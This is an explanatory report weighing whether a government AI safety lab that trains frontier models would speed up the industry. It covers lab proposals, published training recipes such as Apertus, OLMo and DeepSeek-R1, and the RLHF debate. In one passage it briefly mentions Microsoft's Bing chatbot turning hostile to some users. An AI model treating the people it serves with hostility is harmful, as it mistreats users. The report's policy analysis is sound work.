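# Would a government AI safety lab that trains frontier models speed up the AI industry?

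## What a government safety lab would build, and why spillover is a concern

A government safety lab is a body that one or more states run or fund to make advanced AI safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies have built. Since 2023, several researchers and think tanks have called for a larger lab with the money and computing power to work at scale on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They argue that scientists cannot learn how very powerful systems fail without studying such systems.

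People who learn to make a large model safe also learn a lot about building one. They publish papers, change jobs and work closely with the firms that sell them chips, so companies can pick up what they know without paying the full cost of the research. Economists call this spillover, and governments usually hope for it when they fund research. With AI, it could make capabilities (what models can do in general, as distinct from how safely they do it) grow faster across the industry. The concern here is with lawful routes, since theft of models or code is a security problem with its own remedies.

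### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a program plus a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values of those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment in an enormous body of text, code and often images. The program measures the error, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of fragments on many thousands of chips at once. Engineers call both the computation and the chips that supply it "compute".

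A pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a good one. Engineers train it further on worked examples that people wrote for the purpose. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they have the model attempt tasks such as proofs and programs, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, attributes much of the field's recent progress to post-training and to techniques that use extra compute while the model is answering.

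Most of the raw text is on the public internet. The costly data are the labels and examples that companies pay experts to produce, as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes. The paper estimates that the leading training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok-4, cost about $480 million in hardware and electricity, excluding salaries, and that the leading chip cluster cost $3 billion. Extrapolating from past growth, it projects a cost of $6.6 billion for a single run by 2028, but warns that the underlying estimates are rough.

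Each generation of frontier models takes several training runs and many experiments, and failures are common. Testing every idea at full scale would take too much compute, so engineers test ideas on small models and guess which gains will carry over to larger ones, though many don't. A company that knows in advance which ideas fail saves a lot of compute, but papers rarely report failures.

Some of the knowledge that could spill over from a government lab is recorded in papers, code, run settings, logs, data-cleaning recipes, and the model weights themselves. Companies publish some of this material and keep the rest as trade secrets, which frontier developers rely on far more than patents, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by doing the work and mostly take it with them when they leave. For example, an experienced engineer can tell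 whether a training run that has started to go wrong will recover, knows which small-scale results to trust, and can keep a huge cluster busy while parts of it are failing.

Some evidence suggests that skill matters this much. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta had abundant compute and data in 2025 but still appeared to struggle to reach the frontier, partly, they think, because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. Meta is only one company, though, and it may have had other problems. The Centre for Future Generations reached a similar view in its work on institutional design. It favours research programmes that spread grants across many universities, but makes an exception for scaling up large models, which it thinks needs a team that works together for years.

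### Where the lab would get its models

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a follow-up to his Politico essay, Samuel Hammond called on the US government to train models far stronger than any company could justify commercially, including some that might be dangerous. He saw no other way to learn what such models can do years before companies could afford them. He also wanted funding for models that no company would bother to build, such as inefficient ones that sacrifice performance for an internal structure that researchers can interpret.

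His project would bring the heads of the leading companies together to disclose their plans and agree on safety protocols. It would build government data centres with no connection to outside networks, using talent borrowed from the companies. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research and to train their riskiest models in secure facilities. It would also open large models to academic scientists and give government agencies somewhere to train models on sensitive data.

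Hammond sorted research into three tiers by risk. The top tier covered training runs so large that only secured government data centres could host them. In that tier, companies would do their own work under official oversight and also work on a shared roadmap for the most powerful models. Spillover is a concern because the industry's engineers would learn whatever the project learned about training at that scale.

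Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough to push far past industry, at a time when the highest estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-4 was $200 million. According to projections given by Abecassis and colleagues, an ordinary leading training run will cost several billion dollars in 2027 or 2028. A government that wanted to stay ahead of companies today would need a much larger budget. If it spent only Hammond's sum, it would end up roughly level with them and have less to teach them.

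*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches four institutions, one of which is an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. This international collaboration would have a lot of compute, strong engineers and models obtained through agreements with leading developers. Knowledge about building models would therefore flow first from the companies to the lab. This worries the companies most, because a visiting researcher could copy the weights, imitate the model from its outputs, or work out how it was trained. Ho and colleagues think the lab could avoid part of the problem. Researchers can design tests of dangerous behaviour with ordinary query access, and those who study a model's inner workings need the weights but can often use an older model.

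They also warn that such a project might pull safety researchers away from the companies where the dangerous models are. They propose letting company researchers hold dual appointments. This is sensible, but it would also put people who build models for rival firms in the same lab every week.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a "CERN for AI" that would build its own models. The lab would fund basic research on reliability and on how models work internally, then scale the promising results into cutting-edge systems, including large general-purpose models for sectors where mistakes are costly. It would also develop applications and hardware. The lab would cost €30–35 billion over three years, with about €25 billion going to data centres. At least a quarter of compute and staff spending would go to the basic research. The Centre wants the lab to eventually be able to push the limits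 of the world's most advanced systems, even if it does not start there. The data centre budget is of the same order as the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a single leading cluster in 2028, so the lab might reach the frontier for a time, but staying there would require much more money.

Two further plans mix these sources. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized AI countries to pool chips, researchers and data and jointly train frontier models, mainly to avoid depending on American or Chinese models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage proposes that companies and countries merge their existing efforts into one civilian project that would become the leader in the field over time. Brundage used to run policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote the Ho paper.

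### Whether such a lab exists

As of December 2026, no government AI safety lab in Europe or Britain trains frontier models. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a public-private research venture that the French presidency announced on 2 December in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland are behind it. Its founders cite more than €1 billion in resources, including €800 million from private partners over five years, partly as chip time and engineering help.

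The seven states are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, less than half the number Abecassis and colleagues list for Jupiter, a German supercomputer. EFAI has no director yet, and its two legal entities do not exist yet. Its organisers plan to name further contributors when operations begin, in the second quarter of 2027. Its stated interests are models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, and safety is not its purpose.

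CERN is also building an AI model, which may cause confusion. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* describes a partnership that CERN and the French company Mistral announced in October 2026. Their model will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text, so the project is a specialised scientific one, very different from a safety lab.

Britain's institute borrows companies' models, getting early access under voluntary agreements, and its experience this year shows how that approach can go wrong. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports emerged in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, and Anthropic told the institute that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1. By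 October the institute was again testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

The United States and China are harder to rule out. Brundage reasoned that secure American government data centres were probably far smaller than commercial ones, because he saw no large unexplained gap in Nvidia's revenue and no huge line item in defence budgets. That evidence is indirect and does not cover anything that began after he wrote.

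### Five claims that all have to hold

The fear that a safety lab would speed up the industry combines five claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

1. **The lab's staff learn something useful for building models.** They may not. A lab that only runs tests on other people's systems picks up little about training. One that builds Hammond's deliberately inefficient models will learn things that have no direct commercial use, although it may also learn how to run a very large cluster, which does.
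2. **Companies do not already know it.** Leading companies spend more than any of these labs would and publish only part of what they find, so a public lab would often rediscover their secrets. But companies differ. If a lab borrows a model from one developer, that developer learns nothing new about how it was made, while a rival might learn a lot.
3. **The knowledge reaches them.** It can travel in a paper, in an engineer's head, through a joint contract or through a chip supplier. It can also stay put, because the lab does not release it or because the people who hold it do not leave.
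4. **They can use it.** A company needs enough skill of its own to recognise a good idea and build it in, which economists call absorptive capacity. It may also need more compute than it has, and a trick that works on one design of model or chip may be worthless on another.
5. **General capabilities then arrive sooner than they would have.** This is a comparison with a world in which the lab does not exist. If a company would have found the same thing two months later, two months is the most the finding can be worth. The gain also shrinks if chips, and not ideas, are what holds progress back, or if the lab hired away engineers who would otherwise have been building commercial models.

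As an illustration, if each of the five claims had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5). Someone who finds every step plausible should therefore still expect most findings to change nothing.

That is only limited comfort, because the chain applies to one finding at a time and a lab with billions to spend would produce hundreds. Dozens could spill over, and one large finding might matter more than all the others together. Which claims are weakest also depends on the lab's design. In the Ho plan the first claim is doubtful, because the lab builds less. In Hammond's plan the third is almost guaranteed, since company engineers would be working in the government's data centres.

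### Harm or purpose

People who consider spillover harmful see safety work as a race against capabilities. Brundage argues that developers need breathing room, because several companies with similar capabilities are competing hard, staff move between them, and none can easily slow down to fix a problem. He wants one project to be far enough ahead to take its time. Its members would secure its chips and data centres and agree on a safety plan before pooling what they know about capabilities.

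On this view, if the lab brings some dangerous level of capability forward by two months, every safety researcher loses those two months, whether they work at the lab, a company or a university. The lab is worth having only if it adds more safety progress than those lost months would have produced. It might well do so, but most of the proposals don't address the question.

Other authors see spillover as a large part of the purpose. The Centre for Future Generations compares its proposed institution to a greenhouse for European industry, expects visiting scientists to take techniques home, and cites the World Wide Web, which came out of CERN in 1989. The institution would release its models openly at first, then license them once open release became too risky. Abecassis and colleagues list "CERN-like spillovers" among the returns that member states could expect even if the partnership never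 reached the frontier. Both groups mainly have in mind firms that lag behind, in Europe and elsewhere. Helping those firms catch up does not by itself advance the frontier, but it does add competitors, and Brundage wants fewer of them.

Authors' views on this overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, put his name to both the Ho paper, where the aim is safety, and the Abecassis memo, which points to commercial returns. Everyone wants some spillover, because a safety lab would be useless if its findings never reached the companies. Ho and colleagues would publicise the safety findings and license other commercially valuable innovations, which works only if someone can tell the two apart.

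Hammond rejected the premise because he expected artificial general intelligence to arrive whatever governments did, short of a worldwide crackdown that he thought implausible. He therefore thought it was worth seeing the danger early, even if the project sped up AI somewhat. He wrote that if the danger proved as bad as the pessimists feared, the project might provide the first solid grounds for shutting down AI development.

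## Published training methods

Publication is the best-documented way for knowledge to leave a lab, because anyone can compare what a paper disclosed with what other people's models could do a few months later. How much others can reuse depends on what the lab releases. Some developers release only a paper. Many also release the weights, which makes a model open-weight, and a few add the training data, code and logs, which makes it fully open. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that people who have only the weights can run and adapt a model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

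### From a paper to a company's training run

Apertus is a fully open language model that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes a fairly new optimiser called AdEMAMix. Standard optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, keep a running average of recent corrections so that one odd batch of text doesn't change the weights too much. AdEMAMix adds a second average that goes much further back.

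The Swiss team's report gives test results that can help a company decide whether to switch methods. A small model of 1.5 billion weights finished training with an error of 2.002 using AdEMAMix and 2.037 using the usual optimiser. Error falls very slowly late in training, so a small gap can take a lot of compute to close. The team then combined all the changes that had helped in a model of 3 billion weights, which matched a well-tuned standard model after training on 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens (fragments of text).

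The published Swiss code is a modified version of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training language models. A company that also uses Megatron can copy in the relevant parts, while a company with its own software has to rewrite them. Engineers who rewrite the code can use the public logs to check that their version produces the same error curve as the original.

The expensive part is finding out whether the gain holds on the company's own models. The Swiss team published a version of this test. They used their own recipe to train on the first part of the text that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had used for its OLMo 2 models. Their version reached the same error with 46 per cent fewer tokens at 1 billion weights, but only 30 per cent fewer at 7 billion. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a company planning a model a hundred times larger would want to know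 how much of the saving is left, and it can only find out by training a series of increasingly large test models.

The Swiss team found AdEMAMix unusually sensitive to the limit on the size of any single correction. They set the limit so low that it applied at almost every step, and they still don't know whether it had to be that low.

If the tests go well, the company adopts the method in its next run, since changing a run halfway is risky. The Swiss team tried this with another technique, switching during a run to a more compact number format that made training about 26 per cent faster. After some 300 billion tokens the error jumped, and they had to go back to the old format. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, argues that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three more months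 to train a model with it, while the rival would continue to advance.

A published method can still take a lot of compute to apply. Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that trail the leaders, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying took little compute, they could skip most of those experiments.

### Which publications carry the most

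Records of failure are probably the most useful material per page. The Swiss team's failed switch of number format wasted about 2 per cent of a run of 15 trillion tokens, and anyone who reads the report can avoid the same mistake. Two per cent of the $480 million that Abecassis and colleagues estimate for Grok-4 would be nearly $10 million.

Scaling rules, which predict how a setting or a result will change as models grow, are even more useful to a company that is about to train a large model. The Apertus report describes a problem that such a rule might have prevented. Near the end of training, engineers usually lower the learning rate, which is the size of each correction to the model's weights, and the error drops noticeably. This worked for the Apertus model with 8 billion weights but barely worked for the one with 70 billion. The team suspects that the larger model's learning rate was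 too low from the start, and says that a tight schedule left no time to work out how it should change with model size. An organisation with a large enough cluster could work this out and publish the answer, so that later projects wouldn't have to guess. Universities mostly lack the chips to do this, and the companies that have the chips keep the answers to themselves. A government safety lab with billions to spend would be one of the few organisations both able and willing to find and publish these rules.

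The value of data recipes is harder to judge, because few people publish clean comparisons. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of open-weight models often reveal little about their data beyond its quantity, which may be a sign that the recipes are valuable. Data recipes also transfer easily between companies. A good filter for web text is useful to a company whatever chips it owns and however it designs its models, unlike a trick for one number format on one kind of chip.

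Reinforcement-learning procedures travel quickly too, as the case of DeepSeek-R1 shows below.

Other publications give a company very little. A company can learn from benchmark tables that something worked, but not how. Much of the Apertus report describes compliance work, including removing pages whose owners had since opted out of AI crawling and changing the training objective so that the model wouldn't recite its sources. This work is useful to a developer worried about copyright, but it doesn't make a model smarter. The weights of a model that is weaker than other free models are also of little use to a company, while the weights of a stronger model are more useful because others can train on its outputs. Safety methods that happen to improve performance fall somewhere between these cases and need separate treatment.

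### What OLMo and Apertus gave away

The Allen Institute has been publishing fully open models since Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) introduced the series in *OLMo*. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second generation, which came with all the training code, data, intermediate versions and logs needed to reproduce it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every stage of the third generation, from raw text to finished assistant, including 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text. They also published their tools for removing duplicates at that scale and for turning scientific PDFs into clean text, along with a way to judge small test models despite noisy scores, which helps developers decide what to scale up.

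The main model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $2.75 million, less than a hundredth of the Grok-4 estimate. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most of the 56 days went to applying a finished recipe, and that trying substantial new ideas would have taken much longer. A company that copies the recipe doesn't have to pay for the experiments that produced it.

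Olmo 3.1 Think performs well for its size. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, it scored 78.1 per cent in the institute's own tests, against 70.9 per cent for Qwen 3, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen scored higher on graduate-level science questions (67.3 to 57.5) and on a coding test (90.2 to 83.3), but it was trained on about six times as many tokens. OLMo 2, at the same size, scored 0.9 per cent on the mathematics. Nearly all of that gain came from training the model to reason at length before answering, a method that companies had developed first.

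Apertus scored 0.1 per cent on the same competition. It came out eight months after DeepSeek published a recipe for reasoning models. Its developers had the recipe and the chips, but they focused on covering 1,811 languages and using lawful data. Public labs and companies do not automatically adopt methods that others publish.

The clearest cases of reuse are in other open projects. The Swiss team compared its own recipe with OLMo 2's data. The Chinese company StepFun took some of the mathematics problems for a reasoning model it built in 2025 from Tulu 3, an earlier release from the Allen Institute. It is very hard to tell from outside whether a leading American company has used anything from OLMo or Apertus, since it would gain nothing by announcing it.

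So far, public projects the size of Apertus and Olmo 3 have probably taken more knowledge from industry than they have contributed. Apertus runs on Nvidia's code and uses a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into fragments) adapted from one by Mistral. Olmo 3 was trained partly on worked answers written by stronger models, which is one reason it needed so little data.

### How quickly others rebuilt DeepSeek-R1

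The fastest well-documented uptake of a published method followed DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but explained little about how it worked. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model in stages. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the model only when its answer was correct and in the right format. This produced strong reasoning that was hard to read and switched between languages. So DeepSeek started again, training first on a few thousand readable worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. Next it had the model produce many answers, kept the best ones, added ordinary tasks such as writing, and trained on the mixture. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated),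 a survey, gives the size of this mixture as about 800,000 samples. A final round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests and used a second neural network to estimate how much people would like an answer.

The reinforcement learning used a procedure called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO takes less compute and is easier to copy than the older standard method because it doesn't need a second large model to estimate how well each answer is going.

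DeepSeek withheld the training data and most of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to fill those gaps. By May 2025, ByteDance, Tencent, StepFun, Xiaomi, Hugging Face and many university groups had released datasets, models or improved procedures.

DeepSeek had made smaller models by training other companies' open models on R1's answers, and many of these groups were trying to match them. The table gives their percentage scores on AIME 2024, the previous year's edition of the mathematics competition.

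| Project | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small models | 55.5 | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | – | 73.0 |
| AM | – | 72.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 31.3 | 68.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 20.0 | 63.3 |
| Open-R1 (Hugging Face) | 36.7 | – |
| Synthetic-1 | 30.0 | – |

Two projects matched DeepSeek at the larger size within about a hundred days, but none came close at the smaller size. Part of the reason may be that DeepSeek started its smaller model from a version specialised in mathematics. Hugging Face did the same and still fell well short, so the withheld data probably mattered. The good scores may also be somewhat inflated. Only Light-R1 and one other project explicitly described removing test questions from their training data, and several of the popular datasets contained questions from another standard mathematics test.

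These projects relied heavily on R1's weights. Almost all the worked answers in their datasets came from R1, so the projects copied the model's behaviour at least as much as they followed the paper. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer R1's reasoning skills to another model. That is less than a thousandth of the tokens used in Olmo 3's first stage of training. A safety lab that published its methods but kept its weights private would therefore pass on much less than DeepSeek did. The Centre for Future Generations wants its proposed lab to release models openly at first, which would pass on more than publishing methods alone.

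Other groups rebuilt the reinforcement learning, and companies soon improved on the original. ByteDance published its own variant, which it trained on only 17,000 problems. It rewrote each question to have a whole-number answer so that the automatic checker would make fewer mistakes. Xiaomi applied GRPO to a model of its own. StepFun took more than half of its 129,000 problems from the dataset that Hugging Face had built to imitate R1, so within months companies were building on each other's copies. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September, after all of this work was already public.

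It is less clear how much of the speed came from publication. Several companies had produced reasoning models within months of o1, when they knew little more than that it worked. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one man had shown it was possible. He also mentions that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months using limited public information. If good teams can reproduce a result in four to seven months without the full method, publishing the method saves them part of that time.

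*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models only became good enough for serious coding in the summer of 2026. That is surely too strong, but high scores on mathematics competitions overstated how useful early open models were.

### Who gains when a method becomes public

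Better training algorithms, like cheaper chips, have two effects, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more organisations can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody had reached before. As an example of falling training costs, the paper cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

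Suppose a leading company can spend $400 million on a training run, a trailing company $100 million and a university group $10 million. With today's methods, capability X costs $150 million to train and a more advanced capability Y costs $600 million, so only the leader can build X and nobody can build Y. A public lab then publishes a method that halves the compute, and therefore the cost, needed for any result. The table shows how much each company or group would have to spend using today's methods to match what its budget can achieve before and after publication, in millions of dollars.

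| | If nobody knew the method | If the leader already used it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 400 → 800 | 800 → 800 |
| Trailing company | 100 → 200 | 100 → 200 |
| University group | 10 → 20 | 10 → 20 |

In the middle column, the trailing company gets X, which is the access effect, and the leader gets Y, which is the performance effect and moves the frontier. The leader still has four times as much effective compute, so the trailing company has not caught up.

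In the right-hand column, the leader had found the method earlier and kept it secret, so it could already build Y and gains nothing from publication. The trailing company still gets X, and the leader's advantage shrinks from eight times to four.

For someone who fears that the most powerful systems will arrive too soon, publishing training methods matters only if the lab finds something the leading company doesn't know. Publication helps the trailing company either way, which should concern anyone who fears that too many organisations will be able to build dangerous models. It also shortens the period between a leader's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to others, which Pilz and colleagues emphasise because that is when defenders can prepare.

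The paper's basic model assumes fixed budgets and equal access to new methods, and the paper later relaxes both assumptions. Leaders have raised their budgets faster than everyone else, which widens the gap again. But some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and once the leaders are close to a ceiling like that, each improvement mostly helps the rest catch up.

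### How far open models trail

If knowledge spreads quickly, open-weight models should stay close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured the gap in May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day between 1 January and 28 May, it found the last date when the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag was six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

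In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months since the start of 2023. Newer, narrower measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects this work, lists six to seven months in cyber skills (October 2026) and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026).

The four-month figure is probably too low. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as always catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. That is what the performance effect predicts. But Interconnects expects open models to stay close in coding, where there is plenty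 of public code to learn from and a computer can check the answers.

If a lab published everything the leaders know, companies at the level of the best open models could at most catch up to the current frontier. That would gain them roughly four to seven months, the length of the lag, and they would still need the chips and a training run to get there. Companies further back could gain more.

The lag has also stayed short even though the leading companies stopped publishing their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI explained the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If trailing companies depended mainly on the leaders' papers, they should have fallen far behind since then. They seem to get much of what they need by hiring people, training on the leaders' outputs and working things out for themselves. If so, papers from a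 government lab would make less difference than it first appears.

### Do companies already know it?

The leading companies probably already know most of what a modest public lab would publish. AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments, according to Ho, and Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company working at that scale has tried many of the ideas that a public lab would think of, including ones that fail. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that large teams of top researchers often find new methods first and have strong reasons to keep them secret.

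A detailed public training recipe saves most AI companies a significant amount of money. Even at companies as large as ByteDance and Tencent, people built on DeepSeek's work within a few months, and smaller firms used what the open community had put together. The savings are largest when the recipe covers what leading companies don't publish, such as scaling rules and failed runs.

It is harder to tell whether helping trailing companies also speeds up the frontier. It could do so in two ways. First, the leaders read the literature too, and Ho points out that they can copy trailing companies at least as easily as trailing companies copy them, especially when the models are open. ByteDance's variant of GRPO was public, so OpenAI or Google could have used it the next day. Publishing a method also leads many capable people to work on improving it, and the improvements are available to everyone.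 Second, stronger followers could push the leaders to release sooner. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has a good measurement of either.

If a public lab rediscovers and publishes a training method that one leading company has kept secret, it may still save months for that company's closest rivals, who have the chips to use the method immediately. Those rivals belong in the middle column of the numerical example.

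How often this would happen depends on the lab's scale. Olmo 3 used 1,024 chips and Apertus at most 4,096, so neither team could learn much about problems that only appear in far larger runs. Their publications are therefore weak evidence about what a much bigger lab would reveal. A lab with a €25 billion budget for data centres would run into the same problems as the leading companies at about the same time, so its scaling rules and reports of failed runs would be useful even to OpenAI.

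## Safety research that also makes models more capable

Even if a government lab kept its scaling rules and failed training runs secret, it could still pass useful knowledge to companies, because its safety findings do little good unless companies can read them. Some of those findings will also improve products. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company can apply the method to a model it has already pretrained, so it doesn't need to know how the lab pretrained its models.

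Research on how models work inside can also suggest better designs, and a test for dangerous behaviour can be reused as a training exercise. The most debated case is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning is hard to use for tasks such as cleaning a table, where nobody can write down a scoring rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by asking people to compare attempts. A program played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot, and a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving every moment a score, and the program trained to earn high predicted scores. People then compared clips from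 the improved program, and the process repeated.

If the two clips have total scores A and B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Equal scores give a prediction of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

The reward model supplied most of the feedback, so people judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. On some tasks the program did better when trained on human judgements than on the game's real score.

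Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said they worried about systems that pursue badly specified goals and hoped to make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks. The same technique served both purposes, so they had no safety-only version to publish.

Five years later OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, which often ignored what the user wanted. The team hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps to produce InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

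1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

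Human raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 got worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

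RLHF made the knowledge already in the small model easier for people to use, but did not give it more knowledge than the large one. It even lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax" and reduced by mixing some ordinary pretraining back in. For a company, the difference between adding knowledge and making it easier to use hardly matters, since raters now preferred the answers of a model more than a hundred times smaller, and therefore far cheaper to run.

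OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, starting from a newer model, and released it in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. Rivals also adopted the method, including DeepSeek, which used a reward model in the last stage of training R1.

### How much time did RLHF save the industry?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write. He had wanted RLHF to be a base for harder methods in which AI systems help people judge work they cannot judge alone. Critics thought RLHF had mainly made AI more profitable and so hastened the danger from AI.

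Christiano replied that imitation, the first InstructGPT step, works nearly as well as the full method. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then others would surely have developed it. He also said that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. In his view, holding back a method that makes models useful causes the world to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, but he called this a wild guess.

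Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. When they compared estimates, the two were closer than they had sounded. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He gave this money several times the weight of other AI investment, because much of it went to companies aiming directly at human-level AI, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between Google and Microsoft.

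Christiano and Habryka differed most over whether imitation alone would have produced a product like ChatGPT. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released two versions of its model, one tuned on highly rated answers and one with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them, though OpenAI may have changed the training data as well. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile to some users in early 2023. He believed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and ended up with something it could not sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

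Habryka was probably right that average quality is the wrong measure. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers, and he thought the biggest obstacle for earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things. He also noted that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT the only other company to set up RLHF was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. That makes it less likely that someone else was about to do the same. But OpenAI's underlying models improved a lot in those years, and ChatGPT was free and easy to use.

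All these figures are guesses by people with a stake in the answer. Even so, Habryka's highest estimate is under four months, for what he considered by far the most successful AI product to date, and few safety findings would have nearly as large an effect.

One commenter argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have done much good either. Christiano replied that getting things sooner is most of what any research achieves. That is a fair reply, but it applies to capability gains as well as safety benefits. If a government lab discounts the capability gains from its research because companies would soon find them anyway, it should discount its safety findings in the same way, unless it has reason to think companies would neglect that safety work.

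### Looking inside models

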